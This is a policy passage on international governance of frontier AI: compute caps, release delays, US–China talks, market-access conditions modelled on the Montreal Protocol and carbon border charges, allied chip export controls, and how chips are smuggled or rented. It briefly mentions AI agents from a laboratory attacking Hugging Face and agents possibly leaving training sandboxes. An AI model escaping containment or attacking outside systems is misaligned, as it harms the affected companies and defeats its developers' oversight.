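A cap on laboratories' computing power could follow Osgood's procedure quite closely. The Institute for Progress estimates that each halving of compute would shorten the US lead by three and a quarter months, so a 10% cut would shorten it by about two weeks and a 25% cut by about six. The United States could announce a 10% cut for 90 days, invite China to make a similar one, and go to 25% only if it did. If China did nothing, the United States could lift the cap, having lost about two weeks of its lead.

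China could not verify whether the United States had kept its word. Satellites can show a data centre and its power supply, but not how much of its computing goes into training new models. Kennedy's halt was credible because foreign instruments could detect any test that broke it, but a hidden training run would leave no such trace in the air. The United States would have to let outsiders examine records of chip use, much as Gorbachev let American scientists install sensors. Laboratories would resist this because the records could reveal how they train their models.

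China also has little reason to accept equal percentage cuts. If both countries cut compute by 10%, the leading American laboratories would still have about 16 times as much as the leading Chinese ones. The Soviets refused this kind of bargain in 1967, when they were behind in missiles but catching up. By the early 1980s they were ahead and favoured a freeze on nuclear forces, which Reagan opposed. Cooper uses this reversal to show that a government's view of a limit depends on whether the limit would keep it ahead or behind.

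*What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) cites the theorist Hedley Bull's remark that the early arms control treaties helped both superpowers maintain "the existing distribution of power". A cap that did the same for AI would please only the United States. China would probably ask for equal ceilings instead, but American laboratories would have to give up about 94% of their compute to come down to the Chinese level. A ceiling on the size of any single training run might be easier to agree on, because neither country would have to reduce its total compute.

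### A delayed release

Delaying the release of new models would give up less of the US lead than a cap would, and China could see part of what the United States was doing because release dates are public. Outsiders don't know when a company finished a model, but independent evaluators working inside the companies could report that date.

China could respond in a way that anyone could check. Many of its best models have open weights, so it could promise to test each one for a fixed period before publishing it, and any release that broke the promise would be public. Chinese leaders may share some of the same goals, since an open model that helps criminals break into computers can do so in China as well.

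A delay on releasing new models would have the same weakness as the 1963 test ban treaty. The treaty moved nuclear tests underground, where they continued, and a release delay would leave development to continue inside laboratories, where the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from. Governments might then feel that they had dealt with the problem. But the treaty did end most of the fallout, and a delay would give defenders time to fix software flaws before a new model became public. A delay would be a reasonable first step if governments followed it with rules on what happens before release.

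### Racing ahead in order to negotiate

Cooper recommends that a country build up when it has fallen behind, so that it can reach a rough balance. He says that pursuing superiority "would all but rule out" a cooperative agreement. This weakens the case for Americans who want to widen the lead before they slow down or negotiate, even though the dual-track decision seems to support them. His advice applies better to China, which is behind in AI. A Chinese official who followed it would try to close the gap before discussing limits.

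A lead in AI is also hard to use as a bargaining chip. Reagan said publicly what he wanted in exchange for his missiles, and he could destroy them when he got it. The United States has not said what it would accept in exchange for slowing its laboratories, and the people in Washington whom Qian asked could not say how large a lead would be enough. A country also cannot undo what its researchers have learned. The United States could offer to slow future work or give access to its technology, but only if it were really prepared to do so.

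Multiple warheads are a closer parallel to frontier AI than Safeguard is. The United States valued them too much to trade them away while it alone had them, and the Soviet Union copied them within a few years. If American laboratories used automated research to pull ahead, they would probably be just as reluctant to give up automated research, and Chinese laboratories might learn to use it too. START II also suggests that even if China signed an agreement because it was behind, it might abandon the agreement once it had caught up.

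The best reply is that China could expect to win by waiting if the United States made no effort to stay ahead. In the invented example, a rival with a 60% chance of winning refuses every treaty, however much it trusts the other side. So the United States may need to keep enough of a lead, or enough ability to speed up again, to make racing unattractive to China. A cap that it can reverse quickly could meet that need without the United States developing AI as fast as it can.

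### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost the same, but the Americans call the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese call them the AI Dialogue. They agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to meet again in November. Their new channel for reporting incidents resembles the US-Soviet hotline of 1963. It could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it does not limit what either country builds.

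Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). As with Nixon's renunciation, a country loses little by keeping this promise even if the other side breaks it, because no commander gains much from a system that might start a war by itself. Nobody outside the armed forces can check whether the promise is kept.

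The next day Trump went further, telling reporters that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails. He did not say what the joint guardrails would require or when the two governments would negotiate them, and KJZZ reported that the trip had mostly produced agreements to keep talking.

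Neither government has yet tried Osgood's method, which would mean announcing a specific limit on its own developers and inviting the other to respond. The United States is combining talks with pressure. Bessent said in Shenzhen that it would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and Trump said he wanted to sell only older ones. But Trump has not offered to relax the restrictions in return for Chinese restraint, so they are not a bargaining chip either. He also described the limits of this pressure, saying "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves".

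Washington could start by publishing the federal rulebook for frontier models, which it has kept private, along with evidence that it has enforced the rules against an American company. This would not reduce its lead, although it might show developers how to prepare for the tests. It would partly meet the condition in the Chinese state television post that American rules must work against American companies. China could respond by publishing how it tests its own models for loss of control. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

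## Market-access conditions and border adjustment

If China offers nothing in return for American restraint, the United States can still decide who may sell to Americans. A market-access condition requires any company selling in a country to meet that country's requirements, wherever the company is based. The EU already applies such conditions to foreign developers, mainly to protect its own market. A government can also use them to reduce leakage, by taking away the advantage that rivals gain from looser rules elsewhere.

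### How the Montreal Protocol treated outsiders

The best-known precedent is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs. Under Article 4, members had to stop importing the main CFCs from countries outside the treaty from January 1990, and all members had to stop exporting CFCs to those countries from 1993. Members later extended the import ban to products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, car air conditioners and most aerosols (OECD, *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol*, 1997). A company therefore could not escape the treaty by moving its factory to a non-member and shipping the goods back.

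UNEP's original *Article 4* included an exception that let members keep importing from a country that had not signed if they found that it was making the same cuts and had submitted data to prove it. The penalty was for making CFCs without limits, so a country could avoid it without joining.

The trade restrictions in Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol changed what a country gained by staying out. Suppose that giving up CFCs would cost a country $50 million a year, and that it makes $100 million a year in profit by exporting refrigerators that contain them. Without trade restrictions, it saves $50 million by staying out and still benefits from everyone else's cuts. With them, it still saves the $50 million but loses its export profits in member countries. If members make up 20% of its export market, it loses $20 million and is $30 million better off outside. At 80%, it loses $80 million and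 is $30 million worse off. The country is better off joining once members account for more than half of its export market.

The restrictions became more effective as membership grew. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) argue that linking trade to a shared problem like climate change creates, at best, a coordination game, in which each country does best by joining if enough others join and staying out otherwise. A small group may therefore attract no new members.

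South Korea shows how the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked. Its CFC production rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have supplied itself completely. But it also exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty allowed for a later ban on imports from non-members of goods made using CFCs. South Korea joined in 1992. The OECD study lists other possible reasons for joining, including financial help and the ten extra years that developing countries had to comply.

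Trade restrictions were not enough to bring India and China into the Montreal Protocol. Both had huge home markets and made clear that they would join only if they received adequate funding. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to cover these countries' extra costs. The fund began with $160 million for three years and added $80 million for India and China. By 1997 only 24 countries, with about 120 million people in total, remained outside the treaty.

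The OECD study found very few cases of factories moving abroad to escape the treaty. But *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000) reports that some producers in rich countries set up joint ventures in developing countries, where they could make CFCs for longer. Some critics thought these ventures increased CFC use there. If so, this was leakage between treaty members, which trade restrictions on non-members could not prevent.

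Article 4 only partly supports acting alone, because dozens of countries applied it together. The first 46 to ratify the treaty included all the major producers, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. The influence of a country that acts alone depends on the size of its own market.

### Charging for the difference

A government can also use border adjustment, which lets foreign products in but charges for the cost their makers avoided. The leading example is the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. European producers of steel and cement need permits for their carbon emissions, so foreign producers that pay nothing for emissions have an advantage. The mechanism entered its definitive phase in January 2026, after a period in which importers only had to report emissions. It covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and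 electricity.

Suppose making a tonne of steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide costs €70. A European producer without free permits pays €140. When the EU's border charge is fully in force, an importer of the same steel will also pay €140. If the foreign producer has already paid €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide at home, the importer will pay €100. The EU is phasing in the charge until 2034 as it withdraws its own producers' free permits.

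*Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) combines 310 estimates of leakage from 25 studies. The average leakage rate was 14% without a border adjustment and 6% with one. At these rates, if a country cuts its own emissions by 100 units, global emissions fall by 86 units without the adjustment and 94 with it.

The estimates came from economic models, because no country had yet tried a charge like the EU's. Some leakage remains even with a charge on goods, because when some countries burn less fuel, its price falls and others burn more. Something similar could happen in AI if a restriction in one country made chips or researchers cheaper for laboratories abroad.

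The Yale economist William Nordhaus proposed a blunter penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Club members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of the emissions from producing them. In his simulations, agreements without penalties lasted only if they were weak, but small tariffs could sustain a large club that made deep emissions cuts. The club became harder to sustain as its carbon price rose.

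The uniform tariff doesn't require anyone to measure emissions inside a foreign factory. Applied to AI, it would let the United States put pressure on China even if Chinese laboratories sold nothing to Americans, because China sells them many other goods. But it would also penalize a furniture maker in Guangdong for a laboratory's conduct, and the United States has already taxed many Chinese goods since 2018 for other reasons, which leaves it less to threaten. *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, co-written by Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, recommends a narrower approach, with agreements on individual sectors that tie each sector's obligations to trade access.

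There is some evidence that such links help. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that countries ratified amendments to the Montreal Protocol faster when they were liberalising trade. That is only an association, and governments that open their markets may be more willing to join treaties anyway.

### Applying the tools to AI

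An AI model can enter a country without passing a customs officer, so a government would have to apply its rule to the sale. Foreign models reach customers in three main ways:

- A customer sends requests over the internet to the developer's own computers, through an interface. The regulator could order the developer to stop, and could forbid local payment companies to serve it.
- A local cloud company runs the model on its own computers. American cloud companies already host Chinese open-weight models. This is the easiest case, because the regulator has authority over the host.
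- A product contains the model or depends on it, as a car's voice assistant does. The regulator could hold the importer responsible, as the Protocol's members did with refrigerators.

In a fourth case, a foreign company uses an untested model to design a chip or write advertisements, then exports the result. The Protocol's members faced the same problem with electronics that manufacturers had cleaned with CFCs, which left no trace in the finished product. In 1993 they concluded that a ban on such goods was not feasible (UNEP's *Decision V/17*). An AI regulator should probably not restrict goods made with untested models either.

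The regulator would then have to find out how a foreign developer had built its model. It could check some of this itself. British evaluators tested China's Kimi K3 without authority over its developer, and a test for dangerous abilities gives useful results whoever runs it. But no test of a finished model can show whether the developer kept agents inside their sandboxes during training or keeps a more dangerous model in-house.

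To check compliance with these duties, the regulator would need records from the developer, preferably confirmed by an auditor whom both sides accept. When importers have no verified figures for a factory's emissions, the EU's carbon charge applies default values. An AI regulator could similarly presume that a developer had skipped any safeguard it could not document. This would give careful foreign developers a reason to share their records, but the regulator may also turn away those whose governments will not let them. For example, China's data security law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval.

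To enforce a market-access condition, a regulator needs someone within its reach to be liable. The EU's carbon border adjustment charges the importer of steel, not the foreign mill. For AI, the equivalent would be the cloud host, the company that builds the model into a product, or a local representative whom the developer must appoint before selling directly. A host that faced a fine would ask for the developer's test results before offering the model, and so would do part of the regulator's work. If a customer uses a foreign website whose developer has no office or bank account in the country, the regulator has nobody to fine and can only try to block the site.

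### A developer that skips the tests

Suppose an offshore developer saves $200 million a year by skipping tests that a country requires of its own companies. The charge rate that cancels this saving is $200 million divided by the developer's annual sales in that country. The table compares two markets, assuming that the developer earns a 30% profit on sales before testing costs and that the charge does not reduce its sales.

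| | Large market | Small market |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's yearly sales there | $4 billion | $400 million |
| Charge that cancels the saving | 5% | 50% |
| Developer's profit there before the charge | $1.2 billion | $120 million |
| What it loses by leaving instead of testing | $1 billion | Nothing (it gains $80 million) |

In the large market, the developer has no reason to skip the tests once the charge exceeds 5%. In the small market, a 50% charge would exceed the developer's entire profit there, so it would leave and the country would collect nothing. A country can make the developer test only if the developer's profit there is more than $200 million, which requires sales of about $670 million at a 30% margin. Five small countries with the same rule could together make the developer test, since its combined profit from them would be $600 million.

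These percentages are higher than the charge needed just to make competition fair. If the developer sells $8 billion worldwide, skipping the tests saves it $200 million, or 2.5% of its sales, and a 2.5% charge in the large market would remove its price advantage there. But the charge would collect only $100 million, so the developer would still gain $100 million by not testing. Carbon is different because a steel mill's emissions grow with every tonne it makes, whereas a developer can test a model once and sell it everywhere.

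A charge also lets a developer pay and leave its model untested. That may be acceptable if the aim is only to stop foreign companies from undercutting domestic ones, but the payment does not make a catastrophe less likely. A ban on selling untested models fits a testing duty better and has the same effect on the developer's decision, because a company that earns $1.2 billion in a market will not give it up to save $200 million.

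Neither market-access conditions nor border adjustment is strong enough to spread a capability limit to other countries, because a developer would probably give up even a large market rather than lose a new model's sales everywhere else. Market-access conditions are therefore most useful for rules that are cheap to comply with, which cause little leakage anyway.

### Where the tools fail

Developers that give their models away have no sales to tax or block. A government could still forbid cloud companies to host an untested open-weight model and forbid businesses to use it. The history of CFCs suggests that large companies would be more likely to obey than small ones. After rich countries restricted CFCs and taxed them heavily, smugglers brought them in from countries that still made them. In some American ports, CFCs were second only to narcotics in value to smugglers. DeSombre reports that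 large industrial users mostly avoided the black market because they feared legal trouble and impure gas. The main buyers were garages that refilled old car air conditioners, because converting one to another refrigerant cost between $200 and $800.

If a country banned an open-weight model, banks and hospitals would probably obey, but criminals would not. Smuggling a model is also much easier than smuggling CFCs, since a copy costs almost nothing and there are no physical goods for customs to find. Demand for illegal CFCs was bound to shrink as the old air conditioners that used them wore out, whereas a downloaded model keeps working, although its users may lose interest when better ones appear.

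Market-access conditions also have no effect on a developer that doesn't want to sell in the country. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, and Chinese laboratories probably earn much less from Americans than from customers at home. Like India and China in the CFC negotiations, such a Chinese developer has a large home market and little to lose from exclusion. The Montreal Protocol won those two countries over by paying part of their costs. The United States might similarly have to offer Chinese developers something they want, most obviously advanced chips.

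A foreign military that uses AI has no customers to lose, and its government would not show outsiders its test records. A regulator could refuse market access to a company that supplies such a military, but the company might hide the contract, and the military might be worth more to it than any customer in the protected market.

Market-access conditions and border adjustment fail most seriously with accidents that involve no trade, like the Hugging Face break-in. A foreign laboratory's agents could attack American companies in the same way even if the laboratory had never sold anything to an American. Market-access conditions would reach that laboratory only if it had American customers and the conditions covered its unreleased models. In the formula, these tools mostly reduce the leakage, L, that comes from customers moving to less regulated suppliers. They do much less about dangerous activity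 abroad that would have happened anyway.

### Trade law and retaliation

World Trade Organization rules generally forbid import bans, and forbid members to favor one member's products over the same products from another. Separate rules govern services, which probably include most access to AI models. Both sets of rules have exceptions for protecting human life and for security.

The best legal argument for a condition on market access is that it applies equally to everyone, for a reason the WTO exceptions recognise. According to the OECD study, no country had brought a WTO case against the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions by 1997. An AI rule could copy the Protocol's own exception by admitting any developer that met the standard, regardless of which agreements its government had signed.

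Market-access conditions based on how a model was trained might treat identically behaving models differently, and a government that wanted to protect its own companies could call almost any such condition a safety measure. A case about online gambling shows how judges may distinguish genuine regulation from protectionism. In 2005 the WTO's appeals body accepted that the United States could restrict foreign gambling sites to protect public morals, but found that it had not shown that it applied the same restrictions to American sites that took bets on horse races. The White House accord leaves outside audits voluntary for American companies, so by that reasoning Washington would have to require them at home before it could easily exclude a Chinese model for lacking one.

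Retaliation may matter more than trade law, because the WTO's appeals body has lacked the judges to hear new cases since December 2019. China would find it awkward to object to market-access conditions in principle, since its own filing rule for generative AI is one. It could still object to their effect, and because the United States and China trade so little AI, it would probably retaliate in another sector. When the United States raised tariffs in April 2025, China restricted exports of several rare-earth elements, which American manufacturers need for magnets.

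## Chip controls by a few allied countries

Every frontier laboratory needs advanced chips, including laboratories that sell nothing abroad and are therefore unaffected by market-access conditions. Nearly all of those chips depend on companies in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. A stage of the supply chain that only a few firms or countries control is called a chokepoint.

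Governments can use a chokepoint in two ways. They can deny chips to a rival, so that it cannot overtake them while they restrain their own laboratories. Or they can sell chips only to buyers who accept safety conditions, and hold their own companies to the same conditions. Debates about chip controls often merge the two, although only conditional sales would give China a reason to make its AI safer.

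### From design to finished chip

Nvidia designs its chips in California and sends the designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and has begun to make some in the United States. TSMC prints the finest parts of each circuit with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. It also needs machines that deposit, etch and inspect thin layers of material, many of them from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle.

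| Stage | Main suppliers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon (United States) | Huawei designs AI chips, but the best American ones were about four times as capable in late 2025 |
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | No commercial machine |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips with older machines |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Chinese-made memory went into about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year |

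The chip comparison comes from *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), Senate testimony by Anthropic's head of national security. The memory figure comes from 80,000 Hours, which says Huawei's other chips rely on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

EUV machines would probably take China the longest to replace. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with the technology went on sale in 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Chinese officials wanted chips from it by 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even then, China would have only one machine, and a chip industry needs many. Memory looks easier, since Chinese companies already make some.

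Until it has extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, SMIC has to print each fine layer in several passes with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which is slower and produces more defective chips.

A rival can buy chips or make them, so a government that wants to deny them has to block both routes. No single government controls every stage of production. The United States can stop Nvidia from shipping chips, but a Dutch company makes the lithography machines used to produce them, and Korean companies make most of the memory. A world treaty would need the signature of China, the main target of the current controls, but the five allied governments could act without China.

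### How the controls grew and loosened

The Dutch government has kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019, at American urging. The first broad American rule, issued on 7 October 2022, restricted sales to China of advanced chips, equipment for making them and supplies for supercomputers. Nvidia then designed slightly slower chips that fell within the limits. A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended the limits to cover those chips with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

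Japan began to require export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands did the same for the more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines that September. Neither country's rules named China, and the Dutch cited their own national security.

In December 2024 the United States stopped sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. It also claimed authority over more chipmaking tools that foreign companies produce with American technology, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). That claim lets the United States impose alone some controls that would otherwise require an agreement among allies.

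The United States loosened its controls on reduced and older chips. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, then allowed them again that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 the administration agreed to sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power.

Chinese companies gained little from this change. Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for the technology company Tencent, but none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. Beijing had told its companies to hold off on buying them to protect its own chip industry. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China, although it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

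### The rule on overseas data centres

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers chips that Chinese companies use but do not own. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The requirement also applies to a data centre that already has the chips and later takes on such a customer.

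The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Even at full speed, 750 H100s would need more than four years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that bring a model under California's law. The rule therefore leaves room for small experiments but not for renting enough chips at one site to train a frontier model. A company could still rent 700 chips at each of several sites, but the rule would add them together if the sites worked on the same task.

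The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The Commerce Department is taking comments until 19 January and could still change the rule.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to give itself authority over remote access. The department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided, which could affect enforcement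 because Commerce has to carry out a rule it did not write.

### The annual defence bill

Congress may soon go further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include three chip bills in the annual defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed.

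- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It also has provisions against remote access.
- The Chip Security Act would tell the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would further restrict the tools that companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron can sell to China. American officials would first negotiate with allies and then impose the controls on foreign companies directly.

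Lau and colleagues had described a version of the AI Overwatch Act with a permanent ban, so the 18-month ban may be a compromise. Negotiators also softened the Match Act. The original text would have forbidden toolmakers from servicing restricted machines in China, but the revised text would allow it with American permission.

Neither house has yet passed the final package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Last year Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded negotiators to drop a bill that would have given American buyers first claim on its chips. Nvidia has less influence now, after a scandal over its dealings with a customer, Megaspeed.

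### Denial or conditions

Existing law aims to deny access to chips. In its November rule, the Commerce Department says it aims to undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A Chinese lab cannot escape the restriction by testing its models or admitting inspectors, because the restriction depends on where the lab is headquartered.

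The January 2026 rule on H200 sales set several conditions (Federal Register, 2026). The exporter had to show that American customers would not have to wait longer for chips, that sales to China would stay below half of sales in the United States, and that the buyer would keep unauthorised users out. An independent laboratory also had to test the performance of the chips in each shipment. None of the conditions concerned what a buyer might train on the chips.

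The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the closest American law has come to conditional supply. It offered advanced chips to companies and countries "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations", in the words of Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Most of these mitigations were meant to prevent theft and diversion, and American laboratories did not have to accept them to buy chips at home. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally repealed it in November.

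Under a scheme of conditional supply, the five governments might agree that no data centre may buy advanced chips unless it records its largest training runs, lets inspectors check the records and keeps AI agents off the internet while they are being tested. The same terms would apply to data centres in Texas, Malaysia and Shenzhen. A buyer that broke the terms would keep the chips it had but receive no more. If a frontier developer must double its computing power every year to keep up, that buyer would have half of what it needed after one year and a quarter after two.

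The United States would need a new law to take part, because the 2018 act behind the present controls covers exports. It does not let the Commerce Department attach safety conditions to domestic sales, such as Nvidia selling chips to a data centre in Texas. The Dutch government could in theory press American laboratories by refusing ASML's machines to any factory that supplied uninspected laboratories. But ASML depends on American parts, which the American government could withhold, so in practice American laboratories would be subject to the conditions only if that government agreed.

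Using chip controls to preserve the American lead also conflicts with using them to bargain for Chinese restraint. If Chinese laboratories can buy chips by accepting inspection, those chips strengthen them and reduce the lead that would give the United States room to adopt its own rules. Denying them chips protects the lead but offers China nothing in return for restraint.

Chip controls also do not produce domestic rules by themselves. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that tighter chip controls and measures against distillation might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. A 24-month lead would cover the 18 months of waits in Häggström's calculation, but a 12-month lead would not. American officials have tightened controls for four years, but Congress has passed no law that would use any of the lead time for safety.

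### The effect on Chinese laboratories

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying controlled American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and lobbies for stricter controls, so it has a reason to select such remarks. Liang had no interest in making the controls look effective, although he might have wanted sympathy from Chinese officials.

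Production figures support the case for the controls. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, in which Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow, since the ratio would also halve if Huawei raised production by half while Nvidia tripled its own. But the falling ratio would mean that China was not replacing American chips fast enough to keep pace. Companies often miss or change their product plans, so the projection is uncertain.

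China probably refused the H200 because Beijing cared more about building its own industry than about meeting its laboratories' urgent need for chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that a country racing to build the best models above all else would not turn down a better chip, which seems to count against a shortage. But Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year to run AI, according to 80,000 Hours, though people normally use such cards for games and design.

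Some chips still arrive illegally. In one case, smugglers replaced the Nvidia labels on advanced chips with those of an invented brand, and their network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said the chips had passed through a chain of customers too complicated to track.

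Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, would be a much larger case. It reportedly arranged about $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, roughly 75 times the value of the smugglers' shipments. Commerce agents investigated it for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. Huang had a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials reportedly considered a Chinese asset. The disclosure contributed to his brief resignation in November. Commerce put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies on 23 November.

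Nobody has proved publicly that Megaspeed sent chips to China. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told senators that the company had found no proof and was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after some of its attempts to inspect shipments were blocked.

Chinese companies have gotten more access to advanced chips by renting them than by smuggling them. Tencent has a deal to rent them from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the trained model. At the usual eight chips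 per server, that is about 2,400 chips, more than three times the new threshold.

Such evasion weakens the controls, but enforcement can reduce it. After the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Some of that trade may have moved to other routes. It is too early to measure the November rule's effect on renting.

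### Substitution, allies and agreement

Critics argue that the controls will make China independent of foreign chips sooner. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of tightening controls. They think the controls may have caused this by pushing China to build cheaper, open and self-sufficient technology.

Anthropic replies that China started its main programmes for chip independence years before the controls, and that better algorithms do not make up for a lack of chips, because researchers need chips to discover those algorithms. Beijing's response to the H200 supports the first point. If Chinese officials discourage American chips even when Washington allows them, looser controls would do little to stop substitution. But the same episode suggests that Beijing learned from past controls not to depend on American suppliers,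 so the critics may be right that the controls made the effort more urgent.

Chinese laboratories were renting American chips and copying American models throughout the period when the gap narrowed. The narrowing shows that the controls as Washington enforced them did not preserve a wide lead, but it is weak evidence about controls without those loopholes, which nobody has tried. Both sides expect China to make better chips eventually, so a government that relies on chip controls to keep its lead under its own safety rules has to adopt those rules while the controls still work.

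The controls also impose costs on allies. ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that the United States drew Japan and the Netherlands into the dispute against their will. It puts the cost to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars but gives no breakdown. The longer Washington forces allies to comply, the more reason foreign toolmakers have to design machines without American parts, which would weaken American authority over them.

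Something similar has happened with models. The day after the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June, the Chinese company Z.ai released a model that it advertised as available across borders. The Japanese laboratory Sakana promised customers a product without the risk of export controls. These are advertisements, but they show that companies expect American restrictions to worry customers even in allied countries.

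Defenders can reply that a common policy would cost allies less than repeated American pressure. If ASML and Tokyo Electron both stop selling a tool, neither loses the order to the other. The Match Act gives allies time to negotiate such a policy, but the threat of American controls afterwards makes their agreement less voluntary.

The most serious criticism is that the controls have blocked progress towards worldwide safety rules. The Cairo Review writer, who has also written with Graylin, argues that no such rules can work without China. He recounts that researchers first proposed controlling computing power to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI, and that American officials later turned the idea against China. He also fears that if Beijing believed American companies were about to reach a decisive advantage with chips made in Taiwan, it might act against the island when it otherwise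 would not have.

Events since he wrote count partly against him. The controls did not prevent the United States and China from beginning their AI dialogue in September. But the talks have produced no limit on development, and China's standards committee lists export controls among the dangers of AI.

Anthropic, like Bessent, answers that talks go best when the United States is far ahead. Supplying chips to Chinese laboratories in return for inspection would give China a further reason to agree. American laboratories would have to accept the same inspectors, which would help to meet Chinese state television's demand for equal treatment. Neither government has proposed such a scheme to the other, and Congress, with its new chip bills, is moving further towards denying China chips.

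## The argument that someone else will build it

Governments deny chips to a rival partly because they fear that it will build whatever they give up. Engineers and companies have a similar fear about their own work, and many use it to justify taking part. Their argument has three steps:

1. If I do not build this, someone else will.
2. So my taking part changes nothing.
3. So it is not wrong for me to take part.

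Politicians who refuse to slow American laboratories because China would carry on make the same argument for a whole country.

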